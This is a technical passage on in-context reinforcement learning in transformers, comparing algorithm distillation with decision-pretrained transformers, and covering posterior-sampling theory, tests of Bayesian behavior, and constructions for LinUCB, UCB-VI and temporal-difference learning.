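That is good evidence that a transformer can copy a learning algorithm from its logs. But UCB only applies a short formula to a tally of past results, as does the Gittins index method that Duan and colleagues' network had imitated. The bandit result therefore doesn't show whether the transformers trained on the dark room tasks copied anything as complicated as A3C.

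The simplest version of the rule, going back to the first reward and staying there, can't explain the results in Key-to-Door. The key gives a reward only once per episode, so an agent following that rule would earn 1 out of a possible 2. Laskin and colleagues report nearly optimal returns, so their model must also have gone on to the door. It also can't have replayed the moves of an earlier success, as it could in Dark Room, because each episode starts from a different cell. It had to work out the direction from its current position.

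A slightly longer rule, which is to go to the place of the first reward and then to the place of the second, explains all of this. Two random cells in the room are about 5.9 steps apart on average, so once the agent knows both places it needs about 12 of its 50 steps. The large number of tasks is also not much of an obstacle, because all 6,561 are combinations of 81 places for the key and the same 81 for the door. If the researchers drew the 2,000 training tasks evenly, each cell held the key in about 25 of them and the door in about 25. An unseen task was then nearly always a new pairing of two familiar places.

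In the experiment that varied the number of training tasks, 37 tasks drawn at random would have put the key in only about 30 of the room's 81 cells, 151 tasks in about 69, and 1,212 tasks almost certainly in all of them. So the models became good only after training had covered nearly the whole room. The model trained on 37 tasks still improved a little, even though most of the test keys lay in cells where it had never seen one. It may have learned to return to any rewarded cell, even an unfamiliar one, or it may have improved only on the tasks with familiar cells. An average over all test tasks can't show which.

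One commenter pointed out that Watermaze is larger than Dark Room and harder to see in. To return to the platform, the model has to recognize from images where it is and which way it faces. But the transformer can learn this skill in its weights during training, and the same skill works for every task. Only the platform's location changes between tasks, so the critic explained Watermaze the same way as Dark Room.

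The experiment with borrowed experience suggests that the agent improves more gradually than the simple rule predicts. Once the context contains a rewarded episode, an agent that follows the rule should play perfectly in the next one, and the quality of the borrowed play should make no further difference. Laskin and colleagues instead found steady improvement, which was faster when the borrowed play came from a better policy. Averaging could explain part of this, because a better policy is more likely to have reached the goal at least once in the borrowed stretch. That explanation is weaker for half-trained policies, which already reach the goal in many episodes.

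The distilled models also seem to learn too slowly to be following the bare rule. Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024), in *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, write that the earlier in-context method needed hundreds of episodes to learn new grid-world tasks, while their own needed tens. Random wandering followed by a direct return would take tens of episodes for most Dark Room goals. An imitation of A3C would be expected to improve slowly, given the inherited delays that Son and colleagues describe.

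The critic had allowed for this by amending the rule so that the model acts less competently the more its context looks like a beginner's record. The amended rule can account for slow progress and for the advantage of a better starting policy. It is also much closer to what Laskin and colleagues claim. A model that estimates the learner's current skill, identifies where the reward came from and acts slightly more skillfully to reach it has learned to improve a policy, even if only for policies that consist of walking to a spot. The remaining dispute is whether the same model could improve at anything else.

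A commenter wondered why a model trained to imitate whole learning histories is so bad at imitating their slow early part. Perhaps copying the last good episode is such an easy pattern that the model overuses it. A more mundane explanation may be how Laskin and colleagues saved their logs. Each log covers only one of a hundred agents, so the imitated learner does improve quickly for each step it takes.

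### Measurements that would separate the two

The most direct evidence would come from single runs. Suppose each agent wanders until it hits the goal, with a one-in-eight chance per episode, and plays perfectly from then on. The share of runs that have found the goal after $n$ episodes is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8}\right)^n,$$

which gives 49 percent after five episodes, 74 percent after ten and 93 percent after twenty. An average over 100 such runs looks like a smooth learning curve, though every agent in it went from ignorance to perfection in a single step. Because Laskin and colleagues averaged their curves, the slopes can't distinguish sudden discovery from gradual improvement. It would help to count, in each run, the episodes between the first reward and the first direct walk to the goal. The bare rule implies a gap of one episode, while an imitation of A3C should take many more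 and pass through half-efficient routes on the way.

Researchers could also write the rule, including the amendment about skill, as a small program and compare its loss with the transformer's on learning histories that the transformer has not seen. If the transformer predicts A3C's next moves no better than the program does, there is little reason to think it has learned more than the rule. If it predicts them much better, it must be using features of A3C's learning that the rule leaves out. Researchers could also distill two different source algorithms on the same set of tasks. A rule about goals depends only on the tasks, so it would be the same both times, but copies of the algorithms should differ in how they explore and how fast they improve.

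Changing the rewards would also be informative. A room could contain a nearby cell with a reward of 0.5 and a distant one with a reward of 1. An agent that goes back to wherever it got a reward would stay with the first cell it found, whereas a learner that compares returns would switch to the better cell after discovering it. A goal that gives a reward only half the time would show whether the model abandons it after one unrewarded visit or weighs that visit against earlier successes.

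The results are harder to interpret when the goal moves partway through a run. Run and Ding warn that histories from unchanging tasks may teach a model to repeat behavior that once earned a high return, and may not teach it to detect change. The goal never moved in Laskin and colleagues' training data, so a model that kept visiting the old goal could be following the simple rule, or it could be a more capable learner that had not learned to detect change. If the model began to search again, the rule might still explain it, because the last rewarded episode would soon drop out of the window and the model would go back to wandering. The test would be more informative if the window were long enough to hold both the old successes and the new failures.

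The critic would count it as strong evidence of a fairly general learning algorithm if a model distilled only on Dark Room tasks could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes. Laskin and colleagues trained and tested within one environment at a time, so they did not try this, and only later work widened the range of tasks. The standard is demanding, since a model might fail merely because the observations and actions are unfamiliar. A fairer test would keep the grid and the moves but change what earns reward, for example by rewarding the agent for alternating between two cells or for staying away from one. The transformer could still move around the room as before, but going back to where it last received a reward would no longer be enough.

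## Decision-pretrained transformers: predicting the best action

Expert recordings fail as training data because the expert's choices reveal the task, and a model trained on them learns to treat its own choices as evidence about the task too. Algorithm distillation avoids this by training on recordings of a learner instead. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) kept the expert but filled the context with experience gathered by an agent that doesn't know the task. The expert, which does know the task, provides the best action as the training target. They call a transformer trained to predict that action from the other agent's experience a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT).

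### Training on answers instead of learning histories

To make one training example, the researchers draw a task $\tau$ and collect a context $D$, a set of interactions with that task. Each interaction consists of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. They then pick a query state $s$ and label it with $a^*$, the best action there. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j} \log P_\theta\big(a^* \mid s, D_j\big),$$

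where $D_j$ contains the first $j$ interactions, so training covers short contexts as well as long ones. In their version of Dark Room, a 10-by-10 grid with 100 steps per episode, a context holds 100 random steps and the query state can be any cell. The label comes from a short rule: move vertically to the goal's row, then horizontally to the goal. Nothing in the example shows an agent getting better at the task.

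The order of events matters in algorithm distillation because the model has to predict how behavior changes over time. A set of random interactions has no meaningful order, so Lee and colleagues put each interaction in a single token, give the transformer no positional information, and shuffle the contexts in all experiments but one.

DPT requires knowing the best action for every training task. In a simulated bandit, researchers can read off the arm with the highest average reward, and in a grid they can write a rule, but most tasks allow neither. In those tasks, a trained agent can supply the labels. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes labeling each state in the learning histories with the action that the final, fully trained policy would take. The logs needed for algorithm distillation can therefore also be used for DPT. Later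 methods try to avoid the need for optimal labels altogether.

The trained model can work offline or online without updating its weights. Offline, it receives a fixed record of another agent's interactions with a new task and takes the most probable action in each state. Online, it starts with an empty context, samples each action from its predicted probabilities, and adds its interactions to the context at the end of each episode.

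### Why uncertain predictions produce exploration

Take again the two-armed bandit in which arm A pays with probability 0.8 and arm B with 0.2 in one task, and the reverse in the other. The contexts now record random pulls, and the label is the better arm. When the context is empty, the label is A in half of the training examples, so the best prediction gives A a probability of 0.5. Among contexts with one rewarded pull of A, four in five come from the first task, and the probability is 0.8. After two rewarded pulls of A it is

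$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94.$$

After one reward and one failure from A, the probability of A returns to 0.5, because that record is equally likely in both tasks. The choice of arm is never evidence about the task, since arms are pulled at random in both. By contrast, the model trained on expert logs assigned A a probability of 1 as soon as it had pulled A.

Online, the DPT samples its actions from these probabilities. Over the first four pulls, its chance of picking the better arm rises from 50 percent to 68, 76 and 83 percent, and its expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.61, 0.66 and 0.70. The crude learner that repeats an arm after a reward and switches after a miss has an expected reward of 0.68 from the second pull on, so the DPT overtakes it on the fourth pull and then approaches 0.8.

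Sampling isn't necessary in this bandit, because both arms are equally informative. An agent that always took the arm more likely to be better would already average a reward of 0.68 on its second pull. Sampling matters when one arm is more informative. Suppose A gives a reward with probability 0.6 in every task, while B gives one with probability 0.9 in 40 percent of tasks and 0.1 in the rest. At the start, B is the better arm with probability 0.4. An agent that takes the arm more likely to be better pulls A, learns nothing, and keeps pulling A forever. A DPT that samples has a 40 percent chance of pulling B on each turn until it has tried it. One reward from B then raises the probability that B is better to 0.86, and one failure lowers it to 0.07.

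The loss contains no term for exploration. The model explores because it is still uncertain which action is best and samples its action from its predicted distribution. This is Thompson sampling, which *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) defines as choosing each action with the posterior probability that it is optimal. As evidence accumulates, the prediction becomes more certain, so exploration declines without a schedule.

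*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) had already derived this result for networks trained to predict an expert's actions while their own actions fill the context. It also pointed out that Thompson sampling is optimal for predicting the expert but not for collecting reward. The difference can be large, as in the eleven-arm bandit from *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, where one arm reveals which of the other ten gives a reward of 5. The informative arm is never the best one, so it never appears as a label, and an ideal DPT never pulls it. The DPT would average 11 points over five pulls by guessing among the other ten arms, while the network trained on reward pulled the informative arm first, a strategy that earns about 20.6.

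Exploration also depends on the form of the output. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained with a squared loss on continuous actions learns the average of the possible best actions, and proves that its regret can then grow in proportion to time. Suppose a seller faces one of two equally likely markets. At price $p$, average sales are $100 - 5p$ in the first and $40 - p$ in the second, so the best prices are 10 and 20. The model charges the average, 15. Average sales at that price are 25 in both markets, so if the random variation is also the same, the sales data can't distinguish the markets. The model therefore keeps charging 15, and every round it earns 125 less than the best price would in the first market, or 25 less in the second. Wang and colleagues did not see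 such failures in their experiments, and suggest that random errors in a trained network supply some exploration. For continuous actions, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a training method called flow matching, which keeps the link to posterior sampling.

### When a DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling

In tasks with many states, posterior sampling has to choose whole policies instead of single actions. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyzed a version that draws one possible task at the start of each episode, in proportion to its probability given the evidence. It computes the optimal policy for that task and follows it until the episode ends. Keeping track of the probabilities exactly is usually too expensive. Lee and colleagues prove that a DPT can produce the same behavior without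 computing them explicitly:

$$P_{\text{DPT}}(\xi \mid D, \tau) = P_{\text{PS}}(\xi \mid D, \tau)$$

for every task $\tau$, every earlier record $D$ and every sequence $\xi$ of states and actions in the next episode, where PS stands for posterior sampling.

The proof assumes that the training contexts are "compliant", meaning that each action can depend on the hidden task only through the current state and the earlier interactions. The action factors in Bayes' rule then cancel, as they do for the learners in algorithm distillation, so only the outcomes count as evidence about the task.

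Random play is compliant, and so is a complete log of a learner that starts with no knowledge of the task. Lee and colleagues prove that all compliant ways of collecting contexts lead to the same ideal model, provided they can produce the same set of contexts. It doesn't matter whether the agent in the context played well, because the model learns to play well from the labels.

For tasks with several steps, the theorem also requires a modified DPT that receives the states and actions of the current episode as an extra input. In training, those actions also come from the optimal policy, so the model learns to treat them as evidence about the task. At deployment, it treats its own actions the same way. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor, and the model happens to step left. It then acts as if the goal were on the left and continues in that direction. The same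 self-delusion ruins expert distillation, but here it is useful because it makes the model act on one guess for the whole episode. After the episode, the interactions move into $D$, where only their outcomes count as evidence, and the model can correct the guess.

The DPT in the experiments lacks this input and in effect makes a new guess at every step. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which this makes learning very slow. A chain of states extends $N$ steps in each direction, and only one end gives a reward. An agent that makes a new guess at every step wanders back and forth and needs at least $2^N$ episodes in expectation to get its first reward, which is over a million for $N = 20$. If it keeps the same guess for a whole episode, it learns where the reward is after one episode.

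Guessing the goal again at each step does less harm in Dark Room. If every cell is equally likely to hold the goal, an ideal DPT that guesses this way keeps moving on 99 of its first 100 steps. A true posterior sampler guesses one cell, walks there, which takes nine steps on average from its starting corner, and waits until the episode ends. The DPT may therefore see more of the room in its first episode.

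Through this equivalence, the DPT inherits the regret bound that Osband and colleagues proved for posterior sampling. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the expected regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$C\,H^{3/2} S \sqrt{A K},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $C$ is the largest factor by which any task is more common at test time than in training. Because the bound grows with the square root of $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. For realistic numbers of episodes, though, the bound says very little. With Dark Room's 100 cells, 5 actions, 100 steps and 40 episodes, the expression comes to about 1.4 million even with $C = 1$, while an agent that never found the goal would lose less than 4,000.

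A second bound explains how a DPT can do better than the algorithm that collected its contexts. In a linear bandit, each arm has $d$ known or unknown features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The features stay the same across tasks while the weights vary, so pulling one arm also gives information about the others. Lee and colleagues show that an ideal DPT has regret of order $d\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ pulls, even if its contexts come from a version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. The standard bound for that algorithm is of order $\sqrt{AK}$, where $A$ is the number of arms, which is much larger when there are many arms and few features.

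All of this also assumes that the trained model fits the training distribution exactly. Lee and colleagues cite a result that the average error goes to zero as the number of examples grows, but that average covers only contexts like those in training. Online, the model produces its own contexts, which Wang and colleagues point out can be very different from random ones. An existing bound for this mismatch grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it gives no useful guarantee. To address the mismatch, Wang and colleagues let the partly trained model generate two thirds of the contexts in the later rounds of training.

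### Results on bandits

Lee and colleagues first trained a small, four-layer transformer on 100,000 examples from five-armed bandits. Each arm had a random average reward between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. On 200 new bandits of 500 pulls each, the DPT had about the same regret as UCB and Thompson sampling, though its training data contained no deliberate exploration. It also coped with noise levels that were absent from its training data, and with rewards that were always 0 or 1.

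When the DPT had a fixed record and a single choice to make, it again matched Thompson sampling. It did much better than picking the arm with the highest recorded average, a method that can choose a bad arm because of one lucky pull. It also beat the lower confidence bound method, which subtracts a penalty from the average of each rarely tried arm. That method does well when the record comes from a competent agent, because that agent will have tried the good arms often.

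Lee and colleagues trained another DPT on contexts in which the best arm appeared more often than it would by chance. These contexts are not compliant, since the choice of arms depends on which arm is best. On new records with the same bias, this model behaved much like the lower confidence bound method and did better than the original DPT. An arm's frequency was evidence of its quality in these records because someone with knowledge of the task had chosen the arms, but the same inference would be a delusion if the model had chosen them itself.

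The linear bandit experiment used ten arms and two features, and the contexts came from the version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. The DPT had far lower regret than that algorithm and came close to LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features as input, even though the DPT had to learn from its training data how the arms were related. So a DPT can surpass the agent in its contexts, which a faithful copy of that agent could not do. The DPT improved on Thompson sampling because each of its million training examples was labeled with the best arm, information that Thompson sampling never received.

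### Results in Dark Room and a simulated room

For Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained on 80 goal positions and tested on the other 20. Given a context of random play, which averaged a reward of 1.1 per episode, the DPT achieved an average return of 61.5. A perfect agent that knew the goal would collect about 91, but a hundred random steps can't cover the whole room, so some contexts contain no sign of the goal. Given expert play instead, the DPT was nearly optimal.

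When the context contained a step onto the goal, the DPT went straight there. A simple rule of returning to the last rewarded place would do the same, so this result does not settle whether such a rule explains the model's behavior. Because the DPT succeeded on the 20 goals absent from training, it must have generalized from the 80 training goals to neighboring cells. This generalization is useful, but the proof does not cover it. An exact posterior sampler whose prior covers only the training goals assigns the other 20 zero probability, whatever the context contains. The factor $C$ in the regret bound is infinite for the same reason.

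Another experiment is harder to explain as the model returning to rewarded places. The goal stayed in one corner, but the effects of the five actions were shuffled for each task, so that "left" might move the agent up. The model had to infer from the context what each action did, rather than where the goal was. On 20 new arrangements of the effects, it found the optimal policy every time from 100 recorded steps. Online, it reached nearly optimal play within about one episode of identifying the arrangement. The inference is easy once the relevant steps are in the context, because only 120 arrangements exist and a single step shows what an action does.

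The researchers also used a three-dimensional room with a colored box in each corner. The agent sees small images of the room, and only one box gives a reward. The DPT was faster than algorithm distillation and RL² at learning which box to approach. All four tasks were in the training data, so the experiment tests whether the method can handle images but not whether it generalizes to new tasks.

In Dark Room, too, the DPT learned faster online than algorithm distillation, and it reached a higher final return than RL². The distilled model was also clearly worse than the DPT when given random contexts. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training target, a policy that is better than the one in the context but not necessarily the best. The comparison was somewhat unfavorable to algorithm distillation because its context held 100 steps, or one episode, whereas Laskin and colleagues had needed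 two to four episodes for nearly optimal learning.

The fairest comparison between the DPT and algorithm distillation trains both on the same data. Lee and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training goals. They took the DPT's contexts from these runs and its labels from the trained agents. This DPT did about as well as the one trained on perfect labels and better than algorithm distillation. Another version, with random contexts and PPO labels, was slightly worse in some settings. Perfect labels are therefore unnecessary, at least in a task that PPO can master. The PPO contexts break the compliance condition, because those from late in training come from an agent that has already learned where to go. The results suggest that moderate violations do little harm here.

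### Testing whether trained models sample from a posterior

Scores close to those of Thompson sampling don't prove that a model is doing Thompson sampling. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, looked for more specific evidence in the action probabilities. Under their broad definition, a posterior sampler may start from any prior over tasks, not only the training distribution, and follow any fixed rule for acting in each task. If it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, its action probabilities must have two properties.

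One is invariance to any change that preserves the sufficient statistics, the summary figures that contain all the evidence about the task. In an ordinary bandit, these are the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. In the two-armed bandit, a reward from A followed by a failure must give the same probability, 0.5, as a failure followed by a reward. Chen and colleagues changed contexts while preserving these statistics, either by sorting the pulls from lowest to highest reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with new numbers that had the same total.

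The other is the martingale property, which says that a model can't expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction. Suppose A has paid once, so the probability that A is the better arm is 0.8. Another pull of A will pay with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The belief then rises to 0.94, and otherwise it falls to 0.5. On average it stays where it was:

$$0.68 \times 0.94 + 0.32 \times 0.5 \approx 0.8.$$

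If the average were 0.85, the model would be predicting that its confidence in A will rise, and a Bayesian would already have that higher confidence.

Testing this property requires a model that generates imaginary continuations, including rewards, but a DPT predicts only actions. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm and that arm's reward. GDPT is closer to algorithm distillation because it predicts the next pull and its reward in recordings of Thompson sampling.

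They trained all three models on Gaussian bandits (normally distributed rewards), Bernoulli bandits (rewards of 0 or 1) and linear bandits. Each test used 5,000 samples and a significance level of 5 percent.

| Model | Sufficient statistics | Martingale property |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | Rejected in every test | Not testable |
| DPT′ | Rejected in every test | Rejected in every test |
| GDPT | Rejected in every test | Rejected in 78 of 80 tests |

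The two exceptions were both on Bernoulli bandits, with starting contexts that GDPT had collected itself. One had 50 pulls in the context and 100 imaginary pulls (p = 0.099), and the other had 100 in the context and 400 imaginary (p = 0.094). Thirteen other combinations of lengths in the same setting led to rejection, so the exceptions don't point to a kind of bandit on which GDPT is reliably Bayesian.

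Sensitivity to order might explain these failures, because these transformers had learned position information, unlike the original DPT. Chen and colleagues removed this information from DPT and DPT′, let every token attend to every other, and averaged the outputs, which guaranteed that sorting made no difference. They tested the modified models only on Gaussian bandits. Both still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

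The results rule out exact posterior sampling in these networks, but they are less informative about how far the networks deviate from it, because a p-value measures how clear a difference is, not how large. If a probability typically varies by 5 percentage points from one context to the next, its average over 5,000 contexts has a standard error of only 0.07 points. A systematic error of 0.3 points would then be enough to reject exact posterior sampling, though it would be far too small to affect the score noticeably.

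The tests on sufficient statistics also compare averages for each arm. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits the arms are interchangeable, so a model that treated all five alike would pick each 20 percent of the time on average, before and after sorting, and would pass even if sorting changed many of its individual choices. The rejections in these bandits must therefore come from preferences for particular arm numbers that change when the context does. A posterior sampler can't have such preferences, but they may be a minor flaw in an otherwise good approximation.

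The altered contexts were also unlike those seen in training. Hundreds of rewards in ascending order would almost never occur there, and the replacement rewards were nearly twice as noisy as the real ones. An exact posterior sampler would not be affected, but a network that fits its training distribution well could still make errors on such inputs.

The martingale tests don't alter the context, but the one for DPT′ has a different weakness, because DPT′ learns the reward of the best arm and so generates rewards that are too high whenever it samples another arm. In the earlier example, where A always has a 0.6 probability of reward and B's probability is uncertain, even a perfectly trained DPT′ that drew the reward separately from the action would raise its probability of B from 0.4 to about 0.49 after one simulated pull. GDPT learns the reward of the arm that was pulled, so its test is better,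 as long as its reward predictions depend on which arm it has just drawn. However, each GDPT test starts from a single context.

On Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret was close to Thompson sampling's even though its action probabilities differed. Different probabilities can produce similar regret when arms have similar average rewards. If two arms average 0.80 and 0.79, a model can divide its pulls between them in any way and lose at most 0.01 per pull. Regret is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has the right probabilities, so the regret results of Lee and colleagues can't confirm their theorem.

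Evidence from an earlier kind of model is more favorable to the Bayesian account. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that networks with memory behaved much like Bayes-optimal agents on prediction and bandit tasks, and that each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other's internal computation. These findings are compatible with the rejections because Mikulik and colleagues tested for a close match and Chen and colleagues tested for an exact one.

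## Which learning algorithms the transformers carry out

Tests like those of Chen and colleagues compare a transformer's outputs with those of an ideal algorithm, but they can't show how the network computes its outputs. There are three separate questions: which algorithms a transformer could run with suitable weights, which weights training reaches, and what a given trained network does as it processes its context. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training finds them. A trained network that performs as well as a known algorithm may also be computing its outputs differently, which can only be determined by examining its weights and activations.

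### Fitting an algorithm into layers

In *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2024), Lin, Bai and Mei construct transformer weights for three reinforcement learning algorithms. LinUCB and Thompson sampling solve linear bandits, and UCB-VI solves tasks with a limited number of states and actions.

The LinUCB construction turns a loop in a program into a stack of layers. In a linear bandit, an action with features $a$ has the expected reward $\langle a, w^*\rangle$, where the coefficients $w^*$ are unknown. LinUCB estimates them by ridge regression, which means that it looks for the $w$ that minimizes

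$$\sum_{j<t}\big(r_j-\langle a_j,w\rangle\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum measures how badly $w$ fits past rewards, and the last term keeps the coefficients small while data are scarce. Like UCB, LinUCB then adds a bonus to each prediction. In LinUCB, the bonus is larger for actions unlike those it has tried.

Gradient descent can solve this regression using only sums over past data, which attention is well suited to compute. One step, with step size $\eta_t$, is

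$$w_{\ell+1}=w_\ell-\eta_t\Big[\sum_{j<t}\big(\langle a_j,w_\ell\rangle-r_j\big)\,a_j+\lambda w_\ell\Big].$$

In the construction, the token for the current decision stores the estimate $w_\ell$. Its query contains $w_\ell$ and the number 1, and the key of each past step contains $a_j$ and $-r_j$. Their inner product is therefore $\langle a_j,w_\ell\rangle-r_j$, the error in predicting that reward. The value vector contains $-a_j$, so the attention sum is the gradient descent correction. Lin and colleagues replace softmax with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so they use one attention head (a parallel copy of the attention operation) for positive errors and another for negative ones. A third head applies the penalty.

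Suppose actions have a single feature, and past actions with features 1 and 2 gave rewards of 3 and 5. Without the penalty, the best coefficient is 2.6. With a starting estimate of zero and a step size of 0.1, each layer halves the remaining error, so the estimate is 1.3 after the first layer, 1.95 after the second and 2.275 after the third.

Progress can be much slower with several features. If an agent has tried nearly the same action $T$ times, the data determine one combination of coefficients very precisely and leave the others almost undetermined. A step small enough to be stable for the first combination barely changes the rest. Plain gradient descent then needs on the order of $T$ layers. Lin and colleagues reduce this to order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, with accelerated gradient descent, which carries momentum from each step into the next. A second run of the same procedure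 computes the quantities needed for the bonuses, and a few final layers turn the results into scores.

Acceleration greatly reduces the depth the proof requires, but that depth is still far greater than that of the networks researchers have trained. With 200 rounds, a tolerance of 0.01 and the problem's other constants set to 1, the formulas give about 17,000 layers for plain regression and about 980 for the accelerated version. Lin and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on LinUCB's histories in an experiment with 200 rounds, and its regret came close to LinUCB's. The formulas cover the worst case, and easy data need fewer steps. Even so, the construction proves only that a transformer can run LinUCB, not that the trained eight-layer transformer works this way.

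The transformer construction for Thompson sampling also has a depth of order $\sqrt{T}$. It approximates the square root of a matrix, which it needs to turn uncertainty about the coefficients into action probabilities.

UCB-VI estimates rewards and transition probabilities by counting, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and computes values backward from the last step of an episode to the first. The transformer construction takes $2H+8$ layers for episodes of $H$ steps, however many episodes the context holds. Dark Room, with 20-step episodes, would need 48 layers. Width is a bigger obstacle, because each token's vector has length of order $HS^2A$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. For Dark Room's 81 cells and five actions, that is about 656,000 numbers, ignoring constant factors. Laskin and colleagues used four layers and vectors of length 64, so their transformer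 can't have contained anything like this construction.

### What imitation training guarantees

Lin and colleagues also analyze training. They separate the algorithm that generates the histories from the expert that supplies the target actions. In algorithm distillation the two are the same, and in a DPT the expert knows the task. With enough data and a suitable architecture, the trained model matches the expert's average behavior given the history:

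$$\overline{E}(a\mid D_{t-1},s_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[E(a\mid D_T,M)\,\big|\,D_{t-1},s_t\big].$$

Here $E$ is the expert, $D_{t-1}$ is the record so far, $s_t$ is the current state, $D_T$ is the complete record and $M$ is the hidden task. The average is over every task and every continuation consistent with the history. In agreement with Ma and colleagues and with Lee and colleagues, $\overline{E}$ is the source algorithm in algorithm distillation, while for a DPT it is posterior sampling.

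With limited data the match is imperfect. Let $J(T)$ be the expected total reward over $T$ steps, with every reward between −1 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|J_{\text{model}}(T)-J_{\overline{E}}(T)\big|\le c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The number of training histories is $n$, so four times as many histories halve the first term in the parentheses. The covering number $\mathcal{N}$ is roughly the number of noticeably different algorithms that the architecture can express, so a more flexible network needs more data. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best available weights still are from the target, and more data does not reduce it. The constant $c$ is the same for all problems. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the model can deviate from the target, and the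 other arises because each deviation can affect all later rewards.

The remaining term, the distribution ratio $\mathcal{R}$, measures how much the training histories differ from those that the target algorithm would produce by acting. If $E_0$ is the algorithm that generated the histories,

$$\mathcal{R}=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\overline{E}(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}{E_0(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}\right],$$

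averaged over histories that $\overline{E}$ produces. In algorithm distillation, the numerator and denominator are equal at every step, so $\mathcal{R}=1$.

For a DPT with random contexts, the ratio can be very large. On a bandit with five arms, random play picks each arm with probability 0.2. Once posterior sampling is nearly certain of the best arm, each further pull multiplies the ratio by almost 5, and ten pulls multiply it by nearly ten million. Lin and colleagues suggest adding histories from an algorithm that resembles the target. In principle, this keeps the ratio small. For example, if half of the histories come from the target itself, the ratio can't exceed 2.

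Even with a ratio of 1, the bound is too loose to explain the success of actual models. Over 200 steps, the total rewards of any two algorithms differ by at most 400, while $T^2$ is 40,000. If $c$ is 1, the bound is therefore informative only when the expression in parentheses is below 0.01. With $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 histories, the number in the LinUCB experiment, this would require an architecture that can express at most five algorithms. The theorem is more useful for identifying which algorithm a network learns to imitate than for predicting how closely the network will match it.

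A poor source algorithm therefore produces a poor learner, however many histories there are. Laskin and colleagues obtained faster learning by deleting most episodes from the histories, which is consistent with this because the shortened histories show a faster learner. A DPT isn't limited by its source algorithm in this way, but it has the limits of posterior sampling. Lin and colleagues trained one on bandits with five arms and rewards of 0 or 1, using equal numbers of histories from random play and Thompson sampling. Its regret matched that of Thompson sampling, which was higher than that of UCB.

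The guarantee applies only to tasks drawn from the training distribution. Lin and colleagues report that their early models generalized poorly to shifted rewards or more rounds. Their hand-built weights approximate UCB-VI on every history, so a network with those weights would not have this weakness. The failures suggest that training finds a narrower algorithm, which Lin and colleagues do not identify.

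### Temporal-difference learning, one layer at a time

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) call the construction by Lin and colleagues overly complicated and see no evidence that training could produce it. They chose a simpler problem, policy evaluation, in which they could read the algorithm off the trained weights. The agent follows a fixed policy, and the network only estimates the value $v(s)$ of a state, which is the expected return starting from that state.

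Temporal-difference learning, or TD, is a standard method for this problem. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it computes the TD error

$$\delta=r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)$$

and adjusts the estimate for $s$ in proportion. A positive error means that the reward and the next state were together better than expected. Often the estimate is a weighted sum of features, $v(s)=\langle w,\phi(s)\rangle$, so that learning changes the coefficients $w$.

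Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform one such update per layer. They use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function. Each column of the input holds the features of one state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward between them. With the right weights, the estimates after successive layers follow

$$w_{\ell+1}=w_\ell+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big(r_{j+1}+\gamma\langle w_\ell,\phi_{j+1}\rangle-\langle w_\ell,\phi_j\rangle\big)\phi_j ,$$

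where $\phi_j$ are the features of the $j$-th state, $n$ is the number of recorded moves and $\alpha$ is the step size. The network never stores $w$ explicitly. The row of the input that starts out with the rewards holds the TD errors after each layer, and a separate column for the state in question accumulates its value.

Suppose a state A always leads to B without a reward, and B leads to the end with a reward of 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and each layer corrects its errors completely, the first layer raises the value of B from 0 to 1. It leaves the value of A at 0, because B still had a value of 0 when the layer computed A's error. The second layer raises the value of A to 0.9. If every state has its own coefficient, a reward can therefore affect states only as many steps back as the network has layers.

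To see whether training would produce these weights, the researchers generated random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem. They trained a network with three identical layers on 4,000 of them, using TD to adjust the network's weights. The objective was only to produce accurate values, and every weight could change. Averaged over 30 training runs, the weights closely matched the construction, apart from overall scale. The same architecture can also run a different method, residual gradient, but training did not produce it. As in Key-to-Door, the training tasks had to vary enough. TD did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features stayed the same across tasks.

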